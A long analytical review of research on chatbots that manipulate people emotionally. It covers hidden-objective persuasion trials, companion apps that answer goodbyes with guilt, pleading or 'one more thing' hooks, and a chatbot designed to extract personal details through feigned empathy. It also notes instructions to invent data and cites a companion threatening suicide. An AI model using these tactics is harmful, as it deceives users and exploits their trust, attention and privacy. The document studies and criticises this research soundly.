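The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm and that sophisticated psychological methods add little.

The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the plain hidden-objective chatbot was also working on people's emotions. Its instructions told it to consider users' feelings and vulnerabilities before every reply, and a model trained on so much human writing can use flattery without being given a list of emotional tactics. The experiment shows that the list was unnecessary, but testing whether the tactics themselves were unnecessary would have required a chatbot with the same objective that was not allowed to use them.

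When the chatbot had the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. In the emotional problems, 46% of its replies linked the harmful option with good feelings, for example by asking users to imagine how happy it would make them. Another 15% used charm, and only 5% used guilt. In the financial problems, it used guilt in 2% of replies and relied more on changing the subject and presenting drawbacks as advantages. Leo's sulks and the appeals to guilt that psychologists have studied between people are therefore poor examples of how this chatbot behaved. The counts don't measure how well each tactic worked.

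Most users suspected nothing. For emotional problems, 86% of people found the hidden-objective chatbot helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one. Nobody asked participants directly whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but some raised the possibility in their comments. After financial problems, 29% of those who had talked to the tactics chatbot raised it, compared with 13% for the plain hidden-objective chatbot and none for the neutral one. After emotional problems, the figures were 10%, 8% and 3%, and these differences could be due to chance. People may find it harder to imagine why a chatbot would encourage them to avoid a friend than why it would encourage them to buy an expensive watch.

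### Were people more easily misled about money?

Across all three chatbots, people made harmful shifts in 49.4% of financial decisions and 32.2% of emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust a machine about products because it seems objective, but rely on intuition in personal matters. If so, emotional decisions would be harder to influence.

But these totals include the neutral chatbot, whose users also made more than twice as many harmful shifts about money as about emotional problems. Perhaps the bad products were harder to spot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the hidden objective added 33 percentage points in the financial problems and 30 in the emotional ones, with an effect size of *h* = 0.68 in both. People appear to have been about equally open to influence in the two areas.

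There is only thin evidence that more emotional people were easier to mislead, as one might also expect if the chatbots worked mainly through feelings. In the emotional problems, people with more "affective commitment", which Sabour and colleagues connect with emotional reactivity, tended to do worse, but the result was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.08). Emotional stability made no visible difference. People with lower self-esteem did somewhat worse in the financial problems (*P* = 0.03), but the researchers tested 27 personal and situational factors in each area, and chance alone would produce one or two results like that. They also measured who tended to make bad decisions after talking to any of the three chatbots, not whether these traits mattered more with a manipulative chatbot than with the neutral one.

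### Harmful and helpful aims

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a larger experiment, with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants picked an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships, such as "I feel so alone and I have no one to talk to", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the chatbot's hidden aim.

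Some chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on them, extracting private details or steering the user towards sponsored products. Others had a hidden prosocial aim, such as encouraging the user to seek support from people or consider cheaper alternatives. The rest had no hidden aim and were meant to offer balanced advice. Half of each kind also received a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances. The average changes, in points, were as follows.

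| Chatbot's hidden aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | +3.5 | −0.5 |

According to the paper, a positive number means that people moved towards the hidden aim. The signs of the two prosocial results may be wrong, because the paper's average of 5.8 points for all four groups with a hidden aim is only correct if both results are positive. The prosocial chatbots may therefore have moved people slightly in the intended direction, but their effect was small either way.

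People whose chatbot had a harmful aim moved about 8.6 points more than those whose chatbot had none. That is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, between a small and a medium effect. This is less dramatic than the shifts Sabour and colleagues found, but the two outcomes are hard to compare because a change of a few points can make a person's second favourite option their favourite, while a change of ten points on a 100-point scale may not affect what they do. Reactions also varied widely. The median change across the groups with a hidden aim was only two points, so many people hardly moved and some moved a long way.

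The prosocial chatbots are the most informative part of the design because they were as secretive as the harmful ones and had the same tactics. At every turn, the program offered the model one emotional appeal, such as fear, guilt or flattery, one way of directing attention, such as suggesting scarcity, and one social appeal, such as citing experts. The model could use one of these or none. If the tactics were powerful on their own, the prosocial chatbots should have changed people's beliefs about as much as the harmful ones did.

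The researchers' explanation is that many people already agreed with the prosocial positions and so had less room to move. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. This is plausible, but if it is right, we can learn little about morality or tactics from comparing harmful and prosocial aims. A fairer test would compare people who started equally far from the position their chatbot was promoting.

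Like the others, the chatbots without a hidden aim had instructions to adapt to the user's emotional state. Those with a profile left beliefs almost unchanged, while those without one produced a small change that was significant in one statistical test and narrowly missed significance in another. So an emotionally attentive manner doesn't seem to shift beliefs much unless the chatbot also has a hidden aim.

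The profiles made no significant difference, whether the aim was harmful or prosocial, even though knowing that someone was anxious or lonely might have been expected to help a chatbot exploit them. The researchers suggest that current models already adapt so well to a conversation that a questionnaire adds little. Personality scores are also a weak substitute for what a friend knows, or what a chatbot might learn over months of conversation.

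A later version of the paper adds a smaller study of 115 people with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 points, almost the same as the 15.7 in the main study. But these averages ignore the direction of the change and include people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so they don't show whether Gemini could steer beliefs as effectively as the main study's model.

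All of this happened in a single session, and nobody checked later whether the change had lasted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* mentions an earlier experiment in which conversations with AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a belief formed in ten minutes about how much to rely on a chatbot may change after a good evening with a friend.

### Manipulative language and its effects

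Counting how often a chatbot uses manipulative language may not be a good way to estimate its danger. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compared several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text with how much participants' beliefs changed, and none correlated well.

This may be because people can easily spot and resist a clumsy guilt trip, while a calm recommendation can work without containing anything suspicious. The tactic labels are also unreliable. Two trained people who read the same conversations agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim (0.80), but much less well on which tactic it was using (0.47), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Noisy labels would partly hide even a strong relationship between a tactic and its effects.

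The researchers then had four language models predict each participant's final rating from the conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The researchers take this as evidence that a conversation contains information about how much it will change someone's mind.

It probably does, but the correlations make the predictions look better than they were. At best, the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation between people. Predicting no change for anyone would have been off by an average of about 15.7 points. Without a user profile, the best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3, and two of the other three did no better than the prediction of no change. The models were also given each person's initial rating, which helps with prediction because people who start near the top of the scale can hardly go up, so it is uncertain how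 much of the models' success came from understanding the conversation. According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate how far people's beliefs will move, but in the detailed results GPT-4o underestimated the average change while Gemini and Llama overestimated it.

The amount of manipulative language a model uses may not match its effect on people, so researchers need to measure both. In experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues record how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much participants change. They also look for links between particular techniques and particular outcomes. Participants made some decisions with real stakes, which is an advantage over rating imaginary options because people may be more careful when they have something to lose.

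### Emotional and rational appeals

In an experiment on charitable giving, Genç and colleagues randomly decided whether a chatbot would appeal to feelings, which the researchers in the two experiments on hidden aims did not do. Half of the AI fundraisers were supposed to rely on statistics and research, and the other half on personal stories and open grief or joy. After a three-minute conversation, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to give to a fictional wildlife charity.

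Genç and colleagues predicted that emotional appeals would bring in more money, but found no significant difference. The type of appeal accounted for less than 1% of the variation in donations. This is the most direct evidence from these trials on whether feeling or argument leads people to give, and it doesn't support the idea that feeling matters more.

The study doesn't show that emotional appeals are ineffective. With about 180 people on each side, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations but would often miss one of 0.2, which is about the average effect of guilt appeals between people. The two kinds of appeal were also less different than intended. In a separate test, most people recognised the optimistic rational fundraisers as rational, but only 49% and 38% recognised the two pessimistic ones as rational. Statistics about dying animals may well strike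 people as emotional, even when a chatbot presents them drily.

The evidence that pessimistic fundraisers brought in more money is weak. The difference was small and only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.05), and the researchers had predicted that optimism would do better. They also tested three features of the fundraisers' language, and if none had any effect, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least one would look this significant.

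Their other results also count against the idea that gloomy language works by making people feel bad. People who had talked to a pessimistic fundraiser rated their mood 1.85 points lower, but people gave about €0.52 more for each point their mood was higher. If mood had been the only influence, pessimism should have lowered donations by almost €1 per person. Either the gloomy language worked in another way, perhaps by making the problem seem more urgent, or the difference in donations was due to chance.

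Empathy with the cause was much more closely related to giving. People gave about €1.89 more for each extra point of empathy they reported. This suggests that feelings matter to the decision, but the empathy people reported did not differ significantly depending on which of the eight fundraisers they had talked to. Participants also reported their empathy after deciding how much to give, so some may have reported strong feelings because they had just been generous.

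### The case for information

Research on political persuasion provides the strongest evidence that chatbots change minds mainly through what they claim. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Of the several instructions they tried for how a model should argue, the most effective was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which made the model about 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's experiences first, worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added little, much as in *The Hidden Puppet Master*.

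The information didn't have to be true to persuade people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. False information may also have persuaded people in the charity study, where Genç and colleagues instructed every fundraiser, rational or emotional, to invent realistic data or stories. An invented statistic can bypass someone's judgement as effectively as a guilt trip, so persuasion that relies mostly on information isn't necessarily harmless.

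A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that politics is a poor test of it. Voters who hear arguments about taxes or housing expect facts, and they have no relationship with the speaker to protect. But few facts bear on Maya's question about Leo, and she may want permission as much as advice. The sycophancy experiments suggest that telling people they are right affects them strongly in this kind of conflict, even when the reply contains hardly any new information.

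The reply has some merit, because nobody has shown that the political findings extend to personal decisions. The tactics that Sabour and colleagues recorded don't settle the question. In the emotional problems, 61% of the tactics chatbot's replies used pleasure or charm, while 23% either distracted the user from a drawback or presented it as a benefit. Those last two tactics control what information a person considers. In the financial problems the shares were closer, at 44% and 39%. The chatbot often used both kinds of tactic in the same conversation, so its success can't be attributed to either one.

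The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests. If the chatbot tells Maya that Leo has probably stopped caring about her, it is making a factual claim that will hurt her if she believes it. The hurt may then stop her from ringing. If emotions are judgements, as Nussbaum holds, many emotional appeals should work this way. The useful question is whether people would make the same choice if they believed the same things but felt less strongly about them.

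### What a better trial would separate

The existing trials each isolate something, but none of them separates feeling, information and hidden purpose.

| Trial | What the researchers varied at random | What they left unseparated |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden objective; list of tactics | The objective always came with instructions to consider emotions, and the chatbots were free to say different things |
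| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Harmful, prosocial or no hidden aim; user profile | Emotional tactics came only with a hidden aim, mixed with other tactics |
| Genç and colleagues | Emotional or rational appeal; optimism; authority | The appeals contained different facts, and every fundraiser's purpose was obvious |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Model; persuasive strategy | Strategies that supplied more facts may have differed in other ways, such as how expert they sounded |

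A better trial could start from Maya's question. In four of its five groups, the chatbot would recommend staying away from the friend and make the same ten claims in support. It would use plain language with half of these participants. With the other half, it would add comfort, worry or affection, but no new claims. Half of the participants in each condition would learn at the start that the company profits when users see less of their friends. The fifth group would talk to a chatbot that offered balanced information and no recommendation.

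Suppose these percentages of people decided to stay away. The numbers are invented.

| Language | Purpose known | Purpose hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25% | 35% |
| Emotional | 30% | 50% |

If 15% decided to stay away after balanced information, the one-sided claims and the recommendation would add 10 percentage points. Hiding the company's interest would add another 10 when the language was plain. Emotional language would add 5 points when people knew the purpose, but 15 when they didn't. In that case feelings would matter mainly because they made people less inclined to ask who benefited from the advice, much as Maya's affection for Leo makes it awkward to ask him for proof that he is unhappy. If instead the two rows were the same, the emotional language would have made no difference.

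Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of emotional language (*h* = 0.2), researchers would need about 390 people for each kind of language. To test whether hiding the purpose increases the effect by that amount, they would need about 780 people in each of the four main groups, or more than 3,100 in total. That is three times as many people as in *The Hidden Puppet Master* and over thirteen times as many as in the study by Sabour and colleagues, but far fewer than in the political experiments.

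Keeping the claims the same would also be difficult. "You deserve some peace" sounds like comfort, but it also implies that the friend has treated Maya badly. Researchers could ask other people to read the conversations beforehand and list each chatbot's claims, then revise the wording until the lists matched. They could also ask participants about their feelings just before the decision, since people asked afterwards may adjust their answers to fit what they chose. The decision would need to be real but, for ethical reasons, minor and easy to reverse, such as whether to send a friend a message today or next week.

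Even then, the participants would be talking to a chatbot they had just met. The conversations in all of these trials ended within an hour or so, too soon for anyone to start caring what the chatbot thought of them. The trials therefore mostly test whether emotional language from an unfamiliar chatbot can influence people, which is a weaker kind of exposure than Maya's to Leo. A trial could come closer to her situation by giving half of the participants a friendly chatbot to talk to every day for a month before it made any recommendation. If emotional language worked much better on them than on people who had just met the chatbot, that would be good evidence that attachment to an AI system makes people easier to manipulate.

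## Farewell messages in companion apps

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. That makes the goodbye a convenient point for researchers to look for emotional influence, because anyone who then stays has presumably changed their mind or been slow to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied these goodbyes using chat records, an audit of six apps and three experiments. One message they tested included "Please don't leave, I need you!", which is almost exactly what Leo said to Maya.

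### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, and 11.8% of its 2,198 conversations contained a farewell. Across all three sets, the rate was about 13%. The researchers write in their closing discussion that nearly a quarter of users signal their departure, but that figure is for Cleverbot alone and counts conversations rather than users.

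Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. De Freitas and colleagues infer that more involved users are especially likely to announce that they are leaving. That may be true, but a longer conversation also has more chances to contain a word like "goodbye" for some other reason. A more serious limitation is that none of these records come from the five apps in which the researchers later found manipulation.

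### Six ways of answering a goodbye

For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
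|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going", as the character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
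| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. Across the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 farewells (37.4%) received manipulative replies. Including Flourish lowers the rate to 31.2%.

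The paper has reported this inconsistently. An earlier abstract gave 43%, and the latest one gives 37% but applies it to all 1,200 farewells. The closing discussion still says "nearly half". The counts do give 43% if Chai and Flourish are excluded, but that may be a coincidence. A caption in Tangermann's press article *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* wrongly says that almost half of the *apps* use such tactics, when five of the six did.

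The abstract also calls these "real farewells". The replies came from real apps, but no person was saying goodbye. The audit therefore shows how the apps respond to a new user after four exchanges, and they might respond quite differently to someone who has used them for a year. If people say goodbye to these apps about as often as in the chat records, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would include a manipulative reply.

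The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had also devised the categories, and other people might classify some messages differently. For example, a host might say "You're leaving already?" out of courtesy. Without the category that includes this message, the rate for the five apps would fall to about a quarter.

Some of the more alarming replies may also be part of a story. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer large numbers of characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A person who opens a chat with a jealous vampire may enjoy it when the character grabs her arm. This excuse is weaker for Replika, which offers each user a single companion and advertises it as one "who cares".

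Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It is a public benefit corporation, whose legal purpose includes a social good as well as profit, and the researchers had predicted that it would behave differently from the other apps. But it also differs in its focus on mental health, so the comparison can't establish that the pursuit of profit causes manipulative farewells. Among the other five apps, the rate of manipulative farewells didn't closely follow business model either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates and Chai had the lowest.

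### About three extra messages

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the messages work by paying 1,161 American adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. A notice then told participants to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the conversation by pressing a button, or carry on for up to ten minutes.

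| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Needing the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative messages had a statistically significant effect on both measures. The paper's best-known claim, that they led people to send up to 14 times more messages, is correct. The hint raised the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60, an increase of 3.37, which is more than 14 times 0.23. But the multiple is so large mainly because the average after a friendly goodbye was close to zero. At least 77% of the people who got a friendly goodbye must have sent nothing, since everyone who replied sent at least one message. In absolute terms, the hint added an average of about three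 messages, 15 words and 82 seconds.

The hint was also one of the rarer tactics in the audit, occurring in about 6% of farewells on the five apps. If each tactic is as effective as it was in the experiment and as common as it was in the audit, the average goodbye would lead to about 15 extra seconds of use. That is a small gain for a company that risks annoying its customers, unless attached users respond much more strongly than these participants did.

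The experiment probably overstates how far the messages overrode anyone's wishes, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and some may have been happy to go on. The friendly goodbye also ends the conversation, while the other replies ask a question, make a demand or promise more. A fairer comparison would have included an unemotional reply that still invited an answer, such as a question about the weather. Without one, the experiment cannot separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of giving people something to reply to.

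Other features of the design matter less. Participants received 17 cents for each extra minute, but they weren't told this beforehand, so it can't have given them a reason to stay. The ten-minute limit would, if anything, have made the effects look smaller by cutting off the longest conversations. Paying people to take part could have made the effects look larger or smaller, since paid participants may hurry to finish or may be unusually careful to do everything the task seems to require.

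### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then looked for mediators, feelings that could explain how a message increased engagement. A feeling qualifies if the message changed it and people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more.

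Curiosity helped explain why people responded to the hint. Anger helped explain why all five messages led people to write more, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain the responses. Jessie's claim to need the user seems to have made people less curious about what she would say next. The researchers think people may have found the claim needy.

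They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, 50 for each tactic. In about three quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including 54% of those who had read that Jessie needed them. One participant reassured her, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less tactful, such as the one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". These percentages leave out everyone who closed the chat without replying, so they don't show that most people are polite to a clinging chatbot, but the replies show that some people still follow social rules with a chatbot when its messages break those rules.

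Another experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to resemble the American population, compared the hint with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both lengths of conversation. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such tactics don't need a relationship to work. That is true of the hint, the only message they tested this way. But the hint should depend least on a relationship, because anyone can want to hear the end of a sentence. A plea based on need should work better on people who care about whoever is making it, and ten more minutes with Jessie would hardly have made participants care much more. The researchers acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations might strengthen tactics that rely on guilt.

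Curiosity may also explain less than the paper suggests. In this second experiment, it accounted for only about 6 or 7 of the extra seconds and about 0.3 of the extra messages. If the hint's total effect was roughly the same as before, curiosity explained less than a tenth of it. The ratings may have measured curiosity badly, since people gave them only after the conversation ended. Or most people may have replied just because it was their turn. Someone who hears that there is "one more thing" will ask what it is, respond to the answer and say goodbye again, which takes three messages.

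Whichever explanation is right, these results are weak evidence of emotional vulnerability in the sense that applies to Maya and Leo. Maya stays because Leo's attitude and suffering matter to her. The message most like his plea had the smallest effect of the five, a little under half a standard deviation on both measures, and guilt didn't explain it. If people's anger was indignation at Jessie for trying to stop them, they had slipped into something like Strawson's participant attitude. But people also get angry with a window that won't close, and the questionnaire measured only whether they felt "angry", "aggravated" or "mad".

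### Which messages drive people away

A final experiment examined how these tactics might harm a company. The researchers asked 1,137 people, again chosen to resemble the American population, to imagine using a companion app made by a fictional company. They read one exchange in which the user said goodbye and the app replied, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

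The average was 46 after a neutral reply. It rose to 74 when the app held the user back by the arm, 70 when it claimed to need the user and 60 when it pressed for an answer. The complaint about leaving too soon (48) and the hint (43) made no significant difference. The results for criticising the app to others followed the same pattern. People were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued if its app had been needy or coercive, but those averages stayed below 40.

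The most effective message provoked no measurable backlash, while the needy one was among the least effective and most resented. A company that compared these results would have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the hints. msg global, which appears to employ one of the paper's authors, gives businesses much the same advice on its page *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots*, recommending "curiosity-driven" prompts over coercion and guilt. Following this advice would make goodbyes more pleasant but favour the tactic that kept people longest.

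However, the neutral reply in this experiment was "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion. That may be why people who read it already rated their likelihood of quitting nearly halfway up the scale. The hint might have looked worse if it had been compared with the warm goodbye from the earlier experiment. Participants were also judging a stranger's conversation, whereas a real user might ask what the "one more thing" was every evening for a month and find each time that it was nothing much.

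In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when an app uses this tactic. De Freitas's own data suggest a milder conclusion, because participants rated all five messages, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They noticed something but didn't hold it against the app. Noticing may still help them, because curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate, according to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the announcement of a webinar on the research. The announcement gives no figures, but the claim fits the idea that hiding a chatbot's purpose makes its emotional language more effective.

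### Whether companies intend it

The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies decided that a companion should discourage users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the messages come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. In Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas said that companies might not be aware of the specific forms the manipulation takes. That defence was reasonable before the audit but is harder to accept now, since any company can repeat the test on its own app in an afternoon.

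Researchers have begun to build such tests for chatbots more generally. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language model to check replies for "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers and guilt-inducing remarks such as "I thought you forgot about me". Its list is much broader than the six farewell tactics and includes "It's so great to see you!", with a separate instruction for users who have asked for a chatty friend. A high score would therefore not mean that a chatbot manipulates people as they leave.

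### Goodbyes from people who are attached

Nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the farewell experiments, and nobody has run them on people already attached to a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a later review, describes the participants as a general-population sample. The evidence on attached users comes from interviews, surveys and chat logs, which can show what happens to them but not how much a plea changes what they do.

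For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers at the University of Washington interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study doesn't rely only on their memories. Their companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited participants through online forums and by approaching people who had posted about their experiences. This may have favoured dramatic stories, so the study doesn't show how common such threats are.

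IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man in his fifties, called Martin in the article, who tried to leave an AI character named Quinn. Quinn replied with pleas such as "Keep me anyway". Martin knew that a program had generated the words, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. His situation is much closer to Maya's than anything that happened with Jessie. This is one man's account, but it suggests that neediness may have had a weak effect in the experiment more because the participants lacked attachment than because the tactic is weak.

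Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* reports similar findings from researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff, who analysed 1,131 Reddit posts about Replika and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. People felt more vulnerable when their companion seemed to need them, expressed sadness at their absence or made them feel obliged to stay, and many worried that it depended on them. Those who found their companion warm and caring felt less vulnerable. This suggests that designers can make an app affectionate without making it seem to need anything from the user. But these findings are only associations, and anxious people may be quicker to see need in a chatbot's messages.

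Chat logs at least show what people did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records from people who had long and frequent conversations with chatbots, some running to tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average as after other messages, even allowing for how far the conversation had already progressed. The difference is much larger than Jessie's three messages, but the romantic messages weren't randomly assigned. The figure also includes romantic messages from users, who may have kept talking because they were already in love.

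## Personal information and money obtained through emotional trust

A chatbot that keeps people talking also has more chances to collect personal information. Suppose Maya tells a companion app that she has quarrelled with Leo. It replies that this must hurt, and she adds that she once failed to visit him in hospital and has felt guilty ever since. Anyone who read the chat would know how to make her feel that she owed Leo something. They would also know that Leo had been in hospital, which he never agreed to share.

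### From sympathy to leverage

A sympathetic reply can make it easier to confide. What a person confides may show what they want, fear or are ashamed of. Most friends keep these secrets, but someone with a competing interest can threaten to expose them, or use them to choose an appeal that the person will find hard to resist.

In sextortion, a criminal obtains intimate pictures of someone and threatens to publish them. It often begins when the victim thinks they have met someone who wants a relationship, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, and people in their twenties were the largest age group. Shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help.

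Interviews suggest that sympathy also encourages people to confide in chatbots. Cao and colleagues, in a manuscript from October 2026, report that almost all of their 21 participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some described grief or trauma. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and it comforted her by using its detailed, stored record of those conversations to explain why her feelings made sense.

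Some participants found it easier to confide in a chatbot because they doubted it could care about them, so they didn't expect to feel embarrassed. Others with the same doubt saw less point in opening up to something that seemed fake. A few assumed that a chatbot designed to be empathic would also protect their data better, though a warm tone doesn't show how a company stores conversations. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. When a chatbot failed at a task and then soothed the user instead of fixing the problem, some felt manipulated and less inclined to open up.

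These findings are preliminary. Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already found a chatbot empathic and had used one for therapy or companionship. The participants described their own behaviour from memory. People who want to confide may seek out sympathetic chatbots, so the interviews can't establish that the sympathy caused the disclosure.

### A chatbot designed to collect personal details

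Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 600 people online and kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or answered carelessly. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four styles:

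- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information at every turn.
- The benefit chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The empathic chatbot did the same, but also offered sympathy and acceptance, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality.

Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and could choose the topic, but learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. Its coding agreed well with a researcher's (0.82 out of 1).

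| Style | Personal details obtained | How users saw it | Share of 40 confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest, mostly close to none | Trusted, low risk | 7.5% |
| Empathic | More than ordinary, fewer than the other two | Trusted about as much as ordinary | 10% |
| Benefit | Most, about level with direct | Risky, asked too much | 42.5% |
| Direct | Most | Risky, asked too much | 40% |

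The empathic chatbot obtained significantly less data than the direct and benefit chatbots, though the paper's abstract might suggest otherwise by describing the social strategies as "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". The empathic chatbot's advantage was that people noticed less. Users showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the benefit chatbot. One user of the direct chatbot felt as if they were "being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort about the empathic chatbot's questions, although a few people found its stories artificial and one told it that, as an AI, it didn't need the information.

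People who noticed often gave false or vague answers instead of refusing. More than 90% of those who met one of the three malicious chatbots revealed something, compared with 24% of people who were offered a voluntary form in a separate test. The counts include false details, so the direct and benefit chatbots' lead in true information was probably smaller than it appears from the counts. Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against what participants had told the recruitment website. They were able to check 41 people who admitted giving false details, and confirmed that 40 had.

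People told the empathic chatbot more than the ordinary one mainly because the ordinary one rarely asked for personal details. Comparing the empathic chatbot with the benefit chatbot is a better test of sympathy, because both were meant to help first and then ask, and they asked about equally often. Adding sympathy reduced the number of details people gave. The trial therefore provides good evidence that a sympathetic manner makes people less guarded, but no evidence that it makes them reveal more.

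This may be compatible with what Cao and colleagues' participants said. Counting the details people reveal gives a favourite hobby the same weight as a bereavement, and the most common details were age, hobbies and country. Sympathy could lead people to reveal fewer but more sensitive details. Zhan and colleagues' participants were also paid $4 for a session of about 20 minutes, while many of Cao and colleagues' used chatbots every day. An earlier experiment that Cao and colleagues cite found that people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Whether sympathy increases disclosure probably depends on how long people have used the chatbot and what they came to talk about.

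The largest of the three models obtained more information than the other two. People felt it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier. All three are now old, and a newer model might be better at choosing when to ask. One person discussing their siblings had already shared names, addresses and occupations when an abrupt request for contact details struck them as odd.

### Unfounded concern

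A chatbot could also encourage people to confide by telling them that they are doing worse than they are. Pahuja and colleagues modelled this strategy in August 2026, in a paper labelled research in progress, with no participants or data. Their model gives the chatbot each user's state from the start. A real chatbot would have to infer this largely from what users tell it, so their disclosures would also help it select whom to mislead.

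The model also implies that sceptical users hear fewer lies. If 20% of users are doing badly, and users keep talking only when they think there is at least an 80% chance that they are doing badly, the chatbot can mislead only about 6% of those who are doing well. If a 50% chance is enough to keep users talking, it can mislead 25% of them.

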